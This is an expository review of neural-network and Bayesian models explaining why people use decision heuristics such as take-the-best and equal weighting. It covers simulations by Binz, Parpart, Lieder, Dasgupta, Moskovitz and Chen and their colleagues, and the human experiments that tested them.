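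### The unrestricted network as a control

A network trained on millions of viewers whose first cue is always the most important might rely on that cue however much capacity it had. Binz and colleagues therefore trained unrestricted networks in the same environments to check whether the environment alone could explain the result.

| Environment | Network with β = 0.01 | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
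| Known ranking | Single-cue rule | Leans towards one cue at first, then often combines several |
| Known directions | Equal weighting | Nearly equal weights at first, then more unequal ones |
| Neither | Weighted combinations | Weighted combinations |

The unrestricted networks only leaned towards the heuristics, and only in the first few trials. As they received feedback, they adjusted the weight of each cue to suit the viewer. Adaptation to the environment was therefore not enough to produce a lasting heuristic. Limited feedback within the task was not enough either, since both kinds of network saw the same ten trials.

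The unrestricted network is a better control than the ideal observer because it differs from the limited network only in β. The ideal observer's Gini coefficients spread even more widely than those of the unrestricted networks, but Binz and colleagues gave it no information about ranking or directions. It always assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution around zero, which they acknowledge makes it slightly less than ideal in the first two environments. Its inference is also approximate, because exact Bayesian inference has no workable formula for this task.

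### Why these heuristics in these environments

Binz and colleagues have no general method for predicting which strategy an environment will produce, so they have to train a network to find out. The statistics of the cue weights suggest an explanation, but this is an interpretation of their results that they did not test. For simplicity, the figures below assume uncorrelated cues.

When the cue directions are given, each cue weight comes from the positive half of a normal distribution, which has a mean of √(2/π) = 0.80. The best guess before the first choice is therefore a weight of 0.80 for every cue, which is equal weighting. This guess works well for most viewers because the plain sum of the cues has an average correlation of 0.85 with the sum that uses the viewer's true weights. A network can output four equal numbers without any connections that process the feedback. It would need such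 connections to learn a viewer's individual weights, and at β = 0.01 the gain in accuracy apparently does not outweigh the penalty for adding them.

The same approach fails when the ranking is known. Each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so the best initial guess is zero for every cue, and a network that ignored the feedback could only guess between the films. If four draws from the normal distribution are sorted by absolute size, their average sizes are 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26. The first cue accounts for about 62 per cent of the variance in the weighted sum, the second for 25, the third for 10 and the fourth for 3. The network therefore gains most from learning whether the first cue counts for or against a film. The penalty for learning can be low enough to make learning about the first cue worthwhile but too high for the second.

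When the network knows neither the ranking nor the directions of the cues, every cue accounts for 25 per cent on average. The network still has to learn the signs, but no cue is more useful to learn about than another. Learning should therefore be worth the penalty for all the cues or for none. On this reading, increasing the penalty should eventually turn a weighted combination into guessing, without a stage at which the single-cue rule is best. Binz does describe guessing as the model's behaviour under severe limits.

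The same reasoning explains why the unrestricted networks began close to the heuristics. Before any feedback, equal weights are the best possible guess if the directions are known, whatever the network's capacity. An unrestricted network moves away from this guess as it learns about the viewer, but a limited network has too few connections to do so.

Binz and colleagues did not simulate an environment in which the network knows both the ranking and the directions of the cues, the situation take-the-best is usually meant for. In the film example, the viewer would know that ratings matter most and that high ratings are good. The same explanation implies that the best initial guess would then be the four average sizes, 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26, with a Gini coefficient of 0.31, which matches neither of the two heuristics. A strong penalty might still push the network to one of them, but the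 published results don't show which. So the simulations support the single-cue rule in a narrower case, when people know which cue matters most but have to learn its direction.

The account of how people select a heuristic is also incomplete, because each network was trained in only one environment and never had to identify which one it was in. Binz and colleagues suggest setting the network's initial hidden state according to features of the environment. The results also come from one architecture and one artificial distribution of cue weights. The researchers concede that a strictly resource-rational analysis would need the best possible architecture, which nobody can identify, and that it is unclear how well their tasks represent real decisions.

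### A rival derivation: extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love had derived equal weighting by mathematical proof rather than simulation. They begin with ridge regression, a method that estimates cue weights from data while penalizing large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation η. The smaller η is, the stronger the belief. They then assume that the direction of each cue is known and remove the half of each weight's distribution that has the wrong sign.

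As η shrinks, all the estimated weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach one because every weight divided by η tends to √(2/π), or about 0.80. The shrinkage towards zero does no harm, because a choice between two options depends only on the ratios of the weights. Suppose the data alone give weights of 2 and 0.5 for two cues, each with a standard error of 1. With η = 1, the estimates are 1.11 and 0.67. With η = 0.1, they are 0.087 and 0.081, which is almost equal weighting.

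This is the same 0.80 as in the environment with known directions, since both figures are the mean of a half-normal distribution. In both derivations, a learner weights the cues equally when its initial belief about them never changes. In Parpart and colleagues' derivation, the belief is too strong for any data to change it. In BMI, on the interpretation above, the belief could change, but the connections needed to change it are penalized too heavily.

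Parpart and colleagues found take-the-best harder to derive. The lasso, a related method that tends to set many weights to exactly zero, does not produce it, because with known cue directions the lasso also ends in equal weighting. They therefore built a second model with a separate output for each cue. Its prior suppresses each cue's influence on the other cues' outputs. In the limit, each output depends only on its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity.

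For the film example, validities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 become weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The rating gives an output of +0.9 for film A, and the other three cues give −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. The model still needs a rule for turning these four outputs into one choice. If it follows the output with the largest absolute value, it chooses film A, as take-the-best does. If it counts positive and negative outputs, it chooses film B, as equal weighting does. The extreme prior removes the effect of correlations between cues, but the added decision rule excludes the less valid cues. This exclusion is the part of take-the-best that most needs explaining, and the modeller adds it rather than deriving it from the prior.

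Parpart and colleagues also disagree with Gigerenzer's school about accuracy. They tested their models on 20 data sets that researchers had used to show less-is-more effects. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and predicted the rest, with 1,000 random splits for each. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20 data sets, at every sample size. When the directions were known, even the version closest to ordinary regression beat equal weighting, because it could no longer get a direction wrong. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics succeed because they approximate a sensible prior, and that it is better to give information less weight than to ignore it. However, the best strength varies with the environment, so gaining this extra accuracy requires finding the right strength.

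These results don't conflict with BMI, which allows a heuristic to be less accurate than a full weighted sum if its description is shorter. But they are evidence against interpreting the BMI simulations as a less-is-more effect. Parpart's models don't penalize using information, so they show what a learner without limits should do, which is to keep the data.

### A rival derivation: costly steps of computation

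The other derivation puts the cost in the act of deciding. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, treat a decision as a series of small computations, each with a price. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, set out the method in general form. It has four ingredients: the beliefs a person can hold, the computations that can change them, the probabilities of each change, and a reward. Every computation subtracts its cost from the reward, and stopping adds the expected value of the option that then looks best. A heuristic is a rule that specifies the next step for every possible belief. Let Q(b, c) be the long-run value of performing computation c when the current belief is b. Then

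Q(b, c) = E[ reward(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′) over all next steps c′ ],

where b′ is the belief after the computation. The best heuristic always takes the step with the highest Q. In small problems, a computer can find Q by starting from the final decisions and working backwards.

The film example shows why this method leads naturally to take-the-best. Each computation looks up one cue for both films. The viewer starts with the rating, which has a weight of 2.9, and finds that it favours film A. The other three weights add up to 2.6, so the remaining cues could not change the choice, and the viewer should stop if looking them up has any cost. If the ratings had been equal, looking up the director could still have changed the choice and might have been worth its cost. This procedure has the same search order and stopping rule as take-the-best. If the rating had a weight of 2.2 instead, the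 other cues could overturn the choice if all three favoured film B. The viewer should then look further only if the expected gain from such reversals exceeds the cost.

Lieder and colleagues applied the method to choices between gambles, where possible outcomes replace cues and their probabilities replace weights. The method recovered take-the-best, random guessing, and a new strategy combining take-the-best with satisficing. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2018) again found take-the-best and random choice, each in specific environments. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a much wider range of environments in *Identifying resource-rational heuristics for risky choice*. An earlier preprint of that work, *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, reports that the method recovers both the full weighted sum and take-the-best.

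Binz and colleagues point out that equal weighting is harder to reach this way. A likely reason is that equal weighting requires looking up every cue, just as a full weighted sum does. Its advantage is that the person never has to learn or remember how much each cue matters. A penalty on description length accounts for this advantage, but a penalty per cue looked up does not. A modeller could add a penalty for each multiplication, but would then have to decide how large it is compared with the penalty for looking up a cue.

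| Derivation | Source of the heuristic | Recovers readily | Harder to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme priors (Parpart and colleagues) | A belief too strong for data to change | Equal weighting | Take-the-best, which needs a second prior and its own decision rule |
| Costly steps (Lieder and colleagues) | A charge for each computation | Take-the-best and guessing | Equal weighting |
| BMI (Binz and colleagues) | A price on the description length of the learner | The single-cue rule and equal weighting | Searching cues in order and stopping |

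BMI has an advantage over each rival because it accounts for both kinds of heuristic with a single penalty. However, it does not predict which cue a person looks at first or when the person stops looking, whereas the theory that penalizes each step predicts both in detail.

The accounts make different predictions when all the cues are visible. If the only reason to ignore cues is the effort of looking them up, a person who can already see every cue has no reason to use just one. BMI still predicts the single-cue rule here if the person knows the ranking of the cues but not their directions. Earlier experiments with visible cues had mostly found that people combine several of them, so this prediction might well have failed when tested on people.

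## Simulations of probability judgement, mental control and planning

Researchers have also used networks with limited resources to simulate probability judgement, habits and planning. The limit differs from study to study, so not all of the results are evidence about the penalty on description length that produced heuristics in paired choices.

### Opposite errors in probability judgement

A person who follows Bayes' rule updates on new evidence by multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. People depart from the rule in two opposite ways.

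Base-rate neglect means giving the prior odds too little weight. Suppose that 5 per cent of the machines in a factory are faulty, and that a warning light comes on for 80 per cent of the faulty machines and 10 per cent of the others. The prior odds of a fault are 5 to 95 and the likelihood ratio is 8, so a machine with its light on has a 30 per cent chance of being faulty. Someone who ignores the prior odds would say 89 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman's participants made this kind of error when they judged engineers and lawyers from personality sketches.

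Conservatism means giving the evidence too little weight. Suppose one bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another bag holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the final odds are about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Someone who says 75 per cent has moved in the right direction from 50 per cent, but not far enough.

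Base-rate neglect and conservatism seem to contradict each other, since people appear to trust evidence too much in the first and too little in the second. In 2020, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reproduced both errors with neural networks that had a limited number of hidden units. Binz and colleagues report that the networks received information about each problem's prior and likelihood and learned through training to approximate the Bayesian answer, and that a network with only one hidden unit showed many human biases, including these two.

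A toy network, invented for illustration, shows how this can happen. An experimenter picks bag A with probability π and bag B otherwise. The share of red chips is θ in bag A and 1 − θ in bag B. The experimenter draws a red chip, and the network has to state the probability that it came from bag A. The logarithm of the correct odds is

ln[π / (1 − π)] + ln[θ / (1 − θ)].

A single hidden unit can pass on only one weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the inputs are π and θ, and training has settled on

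4(π − 0.5) + 4(θ − 0.5).

Each term is within 6 per cent of its correct value when π and θ are between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the network's response is too weak, and increasingly so as π or θ becomes more extreme.

| Prior π | Share of red chips θ | Correct probability | Network's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.27 | Base-rate neglect |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.73 | Conservatism |

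In both rows, the network gives the extreme input 61 per cent of its proper weight and the moderate input 94 per cent. Changing how the network converts the sum into a probability would not solve the problem. If π and θ are both 0.375, the sum is the same as in the first row, so the network must give the same answer, although the correct answer is 0.26 here and 0.11 in the first row. A network with more hidden units could give different answers in these two cases. A network with one unit does best in training by giving up accuracy on rare questions to be accurate on common ones.

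In this example, the bias depends on the training questions as much as on the size of the network. Binz and colleagues make a similar point about the actual simulations, in which networks trained on an appropriate task distribution showed context-specific biases. They know of no Bayesian model that captures all the findings from both Dasgupta's networks and BMI. But the dependence on training also gives the modeller some freedom, because different training problems could change where each error appears.

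The result also may not carry over to networks whose description length is penalized. Dasgupta's networks learned to match the Bayesian answer directly, whereas BMI learns to predict outcomes. Binz and colleagues expect the two methods to produce different algorithms when resources are scarce.

### Habits and deliberate control

Many psychologists distinguish simple, automatic mental processes from more flexible, deliberate ones. They have developed such dual-process theories separately for self-control, learning from reward, and judgement. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) simulated all three with a single design.

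Their agent contains two recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. The default network proposes a probability for each possible action. The control network sets the final probabilities, and the agent acts on those. A single training process adjusts both networks to maximise

expected reward − λ × [description length of the default network + KL(control ‖ default)].

The first penalty is the one used in BMI, but here it applies only to the default network. The second penalty grows as the control network's probabilities diverge from the default network's. λ sets the weight of the penalties relative to reward.

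The default network tends to take over frequent behaviour, leaving the exceptions to the control network. Suppose a cue signals a left turn on 90 per cent of trials and a right turn on the rest, and the control network always follows it. If the default network ignores the cue, its best proposal is to turn left with probability 0.9. The second charge is then −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats when the agent turns left and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats when it turns right, or 0.33 on average. To avoid this charge, the default network would need connections that read the cue, which would add to its description length. If left and right turns were equally common, the average charge for ignoring the cue would be 0.69 nats, so the connections would be more likely to be worth adding.

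*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, varied the weight of the penalty on the default network's description length. With a high weight, the default network gave all actions nearly equal probabilities, so the control network often had to depart from it. With a low weight, the default network almost always chose correctly but became very complex. In all four tasks examined, the sum of the penalties on description length and on departures from the default network was lowest when the two had equal weight. Training with equal weights minimises this same sum, apart from the reward term, so the result mainly confirms that training worked.

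In the first simulation of self-control, the agent moved across a grid towards one of two goals. A cue indicated which goal to reach, and it indicated one more often than the other. The complete agent could reach either goal. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent goal, even when the cue indicated the other. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex make similar errors and head for familiar places. The researchers monitored the default network's inputs and found that it had learned to ignore the cue.

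They then trained the agent on the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink colour. People are slow to name the ink when the two conflict, as when the word "red" appears in blue. The agent, which had practised reading more often than naming, showed the same delay. Its default network responded only to the word. On conflicting trials, the penalty for overriding that network kept the control network's output closer to the wrong answer, so the agent needed more cycles of computation to reach the threshold for responding. When the agent could choose between two sets of ink-naming trials, it preferred the set with fewer conflicts, as people do.

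Most people show this interference the first time they try the task, whereas the agent had practised it extensively. To address this, Moskovitz and colleagues trained another agent on words and ink colours only separately. When it first saw the two together, it answered most conflicting trials correctly and did better than an agent trained without the two charges, but it still showed interference.

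When the agent learned from reward, its default network made its behaviour slow to change. Animals trained to press a lever for a reward keep pressing for a while after the reward stops depending on it, and they persist for longer after more training. The agent did the same. During long training, the default network gradually copied the rewarded response, and the penalty for overriding the default network then made the control network less likely to abandon that response. Removing the default network reduced the effect. In another simulation, the agent tended to repeat earlier choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do when the chances of reward drift over time, but an agent trained only for reward did not.

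The results were less clear-cut in the two-step task, which tests whether people use knowledge of how a task works. The player picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other option's, and the second stage may give a reward. If a reward follows a rare transition, a learner driven by habit repeats the first choice because it was rewarded, while a learner who understands the task switches because the other option leads to the rewarding stage more often. With carefully chosen settings, the default network showed the first pattern and the control network the second. But across much of the range of settings the networks showed mixtures, and either pattern could appear in either network. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that people and animals show mixed patterns too. Still, because the model can produce so many patterns, matching one of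 them is weaker evidence for it.

In the judgement simulation, the agent reproduced the single-cue rule on the paired-choice task from BMI. When Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the penalty for overriding the default network, relative to reward, the control network began to combine several cues while the default network still relied on one. The two networks' outputs differed more on trials where the agent departed from the single-cue rule. Brain-imaging studies have found signs of a similar conflict in people who override a tempting heuristic.

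These comparisons with people and animals are mostly qualitative. The researchers tested whether effects went in the right direction but did not fit the sizes of those effects. They gave the agent two networks from the start, so training explains how the networks divide the work but not why there are two. They do not claim that either network corresponds to a specific brain region.

The reason for simplicity in this model also differs from the one behind BMI. Training does not penalize the control network's own description length, so the agent as a whole is not short of capacity. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that compressing solutions to old tasks helps an agent learn new ones. After learning to reach some locations in a grid, their agent needed fewer trials to find the shortest path to new locations than an agent trained without the two penalties. If they are right, a person may rely on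 a simple habit even with capacity to spare.

### Choosing what to think about

The control network can override a habit, but it cannot select which memory to recall or which plan to examine next. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make these selections. They built on the theory of costly computations that Lieder and colleagues had applied to gambles. In most earlier work on this theory, researchers specified by hand how an agent stores its beliefs and how each computation changes them. The new network learns to store and update beliefs in its hidden state.

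At each step, the network can take either a physical action, such as picking a snack, or a mental one. A mental action sends a query to a separate module, the information generator, without changing anything in the outside world. This module stands for abilities such as memory and mental simulation. It returns one piece of information, which becomes part of the network's next input. The module is fixed, so the network learns which queries to send and how to use the results.

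Chen and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward minus the cost of its queries. Training makes an action more likely if the rewards that follow exceed the network's forecast, and less likely if they fall short. After 10 to 15 million rounds of a task, they froze the weights. The table shows the three tasks on which they compared the network with human data, with costs in the same units as the rewards.

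| Task | What a query returns | Cost per query | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two or three snacks | A noisy sample of one snack's value | 0.005 for the same snack, 0.12 for a different one | 48 |
| Plan a route through a tree of 11 places | The points at one place and its connections | 0.24 | 128 |
| Accept or reject an offer based on a loop of nine objects | The features of one object, and whether it earns points or ends the sequence | 0.02 | 64 |

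In the snack task, values average about 0 on a scale from −10 to 10, with an SD of 4.3, and the noise in each sample has an SD of 7. A single sample is therefore weak evidence of a snack's value. If the first sample of a snack is 8, the best estimate of its value rises only to about 2.3. Another sample is most likely to change the choice, and so to be worth taking, when a snack's value is still very uncertain or its estimated value is close to that of the main alternative.

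Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths worked out the optimal strategy for this problem in 2021 and compared it with people's eye movements. The new network behaved much like both, and it reproduced most of the human patterns that the optimal model captures. Like people, it tended to turn to snacks that had so far received less attention. With three snacks, people at first looked at the worst one about as often as chance would predict but quickly began looking at it less, and the network's sampling of it declined in the same way. Chen and colleagues could also read the optimal model's estimates, and the precision of each, almost perfectly from the network's hidden state.

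The network's hidden state also resembled activity in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. When a macaque chooses between two pictures, this activity alternates between the values of the two, and the hidden state alternated in a similar way. Both showed more alternations when the choice was wrong.

In the planning task, people had 15 seconds to find a route that collected as many points as possible, and they could see the points at a place only while looking at it. Both people and the network concentrated on places near the start. When they explored further, they favoured routes that had already yielded many points, and a larger penalty for each query strengthened this preference in the network. Both also returned to places they had already examined, which a planner with perfect memory would not need to do. Adding noise to the network's memory made its return visits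 focus more strongly on places that led to high rewards. Unlike the network, people went back to the preceding place more often than chance would predict, perhaps because only they had to retrace their steps.

The design of the model accounts for some of the similarity. The network could not query a place before querying the one leading to it, so it had to plan forwards whatever the penalty for a query. A similar problem affects the third task, in which the value of an offer depends on the objects that follow a starting point on the loop. The network learned to examine the objects in order, moving to the next one in 97 per cent of its queries, and its hidden state changed step by step in the same way as brain activity in people doing the task. But early in training, Chen and colleagues imposed an extra penalty on queries about objects outside the relevant sequence.

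The researchers also chose the costs separately for each task and adjusted a training setting so that the network's behaviour was roughly as noisy as the human or animal data. The simulations therefore show how the network behaves under a given cost of thinking, but do not measure that cost in people. The queries are also not always purely mental. In the planning task, people had to look at a place to learn its points, and the researchers acknowledge that gathering visible information played a substantial part.

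### From possible limits to human ones

A simulation can show that a particular limit, combined with particular training tasks, is enough to produce a pattern in human behaviour. This makes the limit a possible explanation and can rule out the claim that the pattern requires some special mechanism. The simulation cannot show that people have the limit, because other causes may produce the same behaviour. For example, the single-cue rule appears both in BMI, which penalises the description length of the whole network, and in the model of Moskovitz and colleagues, which penalises only that of the default network.

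Base-rate neglect has several possible causes too. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, found support for a model of how the bias shapes beliefs over time, but considered it unclear why people have the bias. A network with one hidden unit suggests that limited capacity could be the reason, but someone with unlimited capacity would also give the stated base rate too little weight if they doubted it.

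To tell such explanations apart, researchers need to change the proposed limit in people and see whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. Binz and colleagues suggest giving people a second mental task to occupy part of their capacity, or studying patients with impaired attention or memory. If description length is the relevant limit, networks trained at a higher β should describe these people's behaviour better.

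## Experiments testing the predicted strategies on people

BMI predicts that people who know either the ranking or the directions of the cues will use a heuristic even when all the information is free. But in most experiments before 2022, people used heuristics mainly when getting information required money, time or mental effort.

### The record before 2022

In 2000, Arndt Bröder asked participants to play stockbrokers and predict which of two shares would be more profitable. They could buy up to four cues, which were yes-or-no facts about the companies, such as whether each was well established. According to Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Bröder classified 65 per cent of participants as users of take-the-best when the cues were expensive, but only about 15 per cent when they were cheap or free. Even the 65 per cent came from a design that favoured take-the-best,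 because Bröder told participants the validity of each cue and let them buy cues only in order of validity.

Three years later, Newell and Shanks let people buy cues in any order. In their first experiment, each cue cost a penny, and a correct prediction won five pence in one group and ten in the other. The group with the smaller prize bought fewer cues. Take-the-best would have needed about 1.7 of the four cues per choice. Bröder and Newell (2008) note in *Challenging some common beliefs*, a review of their own experiments, that people bought more cues on average than the heuristic requires. In a related study by Newell and colleagues, 38 per cent of participants kept paying for a useless cue.

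Time pressure and memory demands had similar effects to money. People under time pressure looked at less information and compared the options one cue at a time. Bröder and Schiffer had participants memorise facts about crime suspects and then judge from memory which was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was much more common in such experiments than in those that showed the cues on a screen. Binz and colleagues cite one study in which 72 per cent of participants used it while a second task occupied their memory, compared with 56 per cent without that task.

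People also adapted their strategies to the payoffs. Across 11 conditions of the stock market game, more people used take-the-best when its expected earnings were higher relative to those of a weighted sum (correlation 0.83). But they adapted well only to a new game. Bröder and Newell report that when the payoffs changed partway through, most participants kept using the strategy they were used to, even after a hint about the change.

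When information was free, most researchers found that people combined several cues. Binz and colleagues mention one clear exception, a 2007 study by Bergert and Nosofsky in which participants gave more than half of the total weight to a single cue. Researchers' conclusions also depended on their methods. In the weather prediction task, people learn from feedback whether combinations of cards predict sun or rain. One team using this task concluded that 85 per cent of participants learned only about cards that appeared alone, while another concluded that 86 per cent combined information from all the cards.

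Binz and colleagues point out that most researchers in this area looked for take-the-best and paid less attention to equal weighting. In most of the earlier experiments with free information, a higher cue value always counted in an option's favour, and the experimenters did not reveal the ranking of the cues. BMI predicts equal weighting under these conditions, so researchers looking for take-the-best would have found little evidence of it. This explanation fits well with a 2009 study by Newell and colleagues, in which participants in a cue-learning task switched to equal weighting when they were told the directions of the cues.

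### The alien contest

Binz and colleagues turned their simulated environments into a game about a sports competition on an unknown planet. On each trial, participants saw two aliens, each with four numerical attributes, and pressed a button to predict the winner. They then learned who had won. The invented setting kept participants from using their knowledge of real sports.

Each participant completed 30 tasks of ten trials, or 300 choices. As in the simulations, each task had its own weights, and participants knew when a new task began. Everyone completed the same 30 tasks, but in a different order. The participants were University of Marburg students who took part for course credit. They could also win a €10 voucher if they got more than two-thirds of their choices right (60 per cent in the hardest version).

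To find out which strategy each person used, the researchers compared several models by the probability they gave to that person's choices. The candidates were the single-cue rule, equal weighting, the ideal observer, random guessing and two others. One of these two was a strategy selection model, which switches to whichever of the first three has predicted best so far in the task. The other was a simple neural network that learns each task from scratch. Equal prior probabilities and Bayes' rule then give each model a posterior probability:

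P(model | choices) ∝ exp( ln L − ½ k ln 300 ).

Here L is the probability of all 300 choices under the model with its best-fitting settings, and k is the number of settings fitted to the person. Each fitted setting thus adds a penalty of 2.85 nats. The single-cue rule, equal weighting and the ideal observer each had one fitted setting, the amount of noise in the outcomes. BMI also had one, the value of β, which the researchers selected by choosing among seven networks with β values from 0 to 0.1.

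The researchers called the evidence decisive when a model's posterior probability exceeded 0.99. A small average advantage per choice is enough to reach this threshold over many choices. Suppose one model gives people's choices an average probability of 0.61 and its only rival gives them 0.60 (both geometric means). After 300 choices, the odds favor the first model by 142 to 1, a posterior probability of 0.993. Decisive evidence therefore shows clearly that one model fits better than the others compared, but that model can still predict individual choices poorly.

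### Results

The table summarises the four experiments. In the first two, BMI largely makes the same predictions as the heuristics, so the researchers left it out when they classified individuals. They included it in the last two.

| Information given | Cues | Participants | Correct choices | Better than chance | Most common best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68.3% | 26 | Single-cue rule (23 people) |
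| Directions | 4 | 24 | 73.9% | 24 | Equal weighting (24 people) |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 71.6% | 26 | BMI (22 people) |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57.1% | 14 | BMI (9 people) |

In the first experiment, participants saw the attributes listed in order of importance and were told about this order. The single-cue rule fitted 23 of the 28 participants best, with decisive evidence for 19 of them. Of the remaining five, two seemed to guess, and equal weighting, the ideal observer and the strategy selection model each fitted one best. The single-cue rule also predicted choices better than equal weighting and the ideal observer at every point in a task, so people did not start with one strategy and end with another.

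In the second experiment, the order of the attributes carried no information, but participants knew that higher values always made an alien more likely to win. Equal weighting fitted all 24 participants best, with decisive evidence for each, which makes this the clearest of the four results.

The third prediction was harder to confirm. The researchers first ran the experiment with four cues and gave no information about their ranking or directions. Over 300 choices, a person needs about 56 per cent correct to score significantly above chance, and nine of the 23 participants scored lower than that. As a group, participants did not improve from the first trial of a task to the last. BMI was the best-fitting model for nine participants, but decisively so for only four. Equal weighting fitted six best, and the other eight were spread over the remaining models. The researchers estimated a 0.57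 probability that BMI was the most common strategy in the population, which is too low to be conclusive.

The researchers then ran a simpler version with two cues. This time 26 of the 27 participants beat chance. BMI best fitted 22 participants, 16 of them decisively, while the ideal observer best fitted three and equal weighting two. They conclude that most people combined the cues, as BMI had predicted.

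Participants improved within a task in every experiment except the four-cue version without information, but they did not improve from one task to the next in any experiment. Binz and colleagues take the lack of improvement across tasks as a sign that people had acquired their strategies before the experiments, through earlier experience or evolution.

### Where BMI did better than the heuristics

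In each of the three main experiments, BMI predicted participants' pooled choices better than any rival model, though the reasons differed between experiments.

When the ranking was known, BMI described 12 of the 28 participants better than the single-cue rule did. These 12 had lower fitted values of β than the others, and the researchers think they used two or more cues. Only five participants had fallen outside the single-cue group in the first analysis, so at least seven of the 12 must have been among the 23 classified as single-cue users. The number who relied strictly on one cue may therefore be well below 23.

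When participants knew the attributes' directions, BMI's advantage over the equal-weighting model came almost entirely from the first trial. Participants did much better than chance on that trial because they knew that high values were good. BMI had learned this in training, whereas the equal-weighting model had to learn from feedback in each task whether a high total was a good or a bad sign. On later trials, the two models predicted choices equally well. An equal-weighting model given the same information as participants would choose the alien with the higher total from the start, so it could probably match BMI here. First-trial accuracy therefore shows that people used the instructions, but provides little evidence about limited capacity.

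The third experiment allows a fairer comparison, because there was no extra information that the ideal observer lacked. At the end of each task, participants also judged whether high values of each attribute were good and which attribute mattered more. BMI explained the judgements about direction better than the ideal observer by a factor of 1.4 × 10²⁴. Across the 1,620 judgements that 27 people made in 30 tasks, this was a small but consistent advantage, with BMI giving each answer a probability about 3.5 per cent higher on average. The models did not differ substantially in how well they explained the judgements about importance.

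People whose choices fitted a higher β also responded faster. The rank correlation between β and response time was −0.42 with a known ranking and −0.36 with known directions. For the third experiment, the article prints a correlation of +0.37 with a z value of −2.54. These two numbers should have the same sign, and the text describes the same relationship as in the other experiments, so the missing minus sign is probably a misprint.

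Binz and colleagues interpret these correlations as a link between shorter descriptions and quicker decisions, but β penalizes storage, not running time. Careless answering could also explain the correlations. The heuristics had an adjustable noise level for each person, but BMI had only β, and networks with a very high β come close to guessing. Someone who answers quickly and carelessly would therefore tend to get a high β, whatever strategy they were trying to follow.

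### Objections to the design

All 102 participants came from one university. Their average age was about 22, and 83 were women. The researchers based the first experiment's sample size on earlier studies of take-the-best. Three hundred choices per person are enough to classify many individuals with some confidence, but they cannot show whether older people, or people less used to numerical tests, would choose the same way.

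A more serious problem is that the ideal observer, one of the rival models, again lacked the information about ranking or directions that participants had in the first two experiments. In the first experiment, the single-cue rule was given the top-ranked attribute, so an informed heuristic was compared with an uninformed weighted sum. The unrestricted network, which had learned about the ranking in training, would have been a better rival model. But it was one of the seven versions of BMI, so it was not included as a rival in the comparison that produced the figure of 23 out of 28.

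The omission matters because the strategies are hard to tell apart. If the cues are uncorrelated and the decision-maker knows the true weights, a weighted sum picks the same option as the top-ranked cue in about 79 per cent of pairs, and the same option as equal weighting in about 82 per cent. Only about 60 of a person's 300 choices would distinguish the heuristic from the full calculation. A weighted sum that started with the right expectations about the first cue would match the single-cue rule more closely than the ideal observer did, and might have fitted some of the 23 better than that rule.

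The instructions may have suggested the strategies. A participant who reads that the attributes run from the most to the least useful may take this as advice to look at the top line, and one who reads that higher is always better may add up the numbers. Neither strategy would then have to come from long experience and limited capacity. The researchers' evidence that people did not improve or change strategy over the 30 tasks does not rule this out, because a strategy taken from the instructions would also be in place from the first task.

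Still, people who know the ranking do not always use just one cue. In a 2008 experiment by Glöckner and Betsch, participants who knew how valid each cue was and could see all the cues mostly combined them. But they also knew the cues' directions, a case that the BMI simulations did not cover. An experimenter could reduce the influence of the instructions by showing the attributes in a random order and letting people learn from practice which one tends to matter most.

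BMI is more flexible than the number of fitted settings implies. A single-cue rule with more noise is still a single-cue rule, but changing β can turn BMI from a near-ideal weighted sum into a heuristic or something close to guessing. Binz and colleagues see this as a strength, because one model can cover individual differences. However, a good fit for BMI is not in itself evidence that a person combined cues, especially in the four-cue experiment, where many participants were near chance. The result of that experiment also depended on whether the other models had adjustable noise. In an earlier analysis of the same 23 people, the heuristics and the ideal observer did not, and BMI was the best model for 15 people. When each model's noise level could be fitted to the person, BMI was best for nine.

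The switch to two cues further weakens the evidence for the third prediction. The simulations and the first two experiments used four cues, so participants in the two-cue experiment had both less information about the cues and fewer cues to combine. People may have combined the cues because combining two is easy. The four-cue version changed only the information, and its results were inconclusive. Binz and colleagues reply that its tasks may have been too short, and that people could perform adequately with more trials. That may be so, but longer tasks would also change BMI's predictions, since they make learning about each cue more worthwhile.

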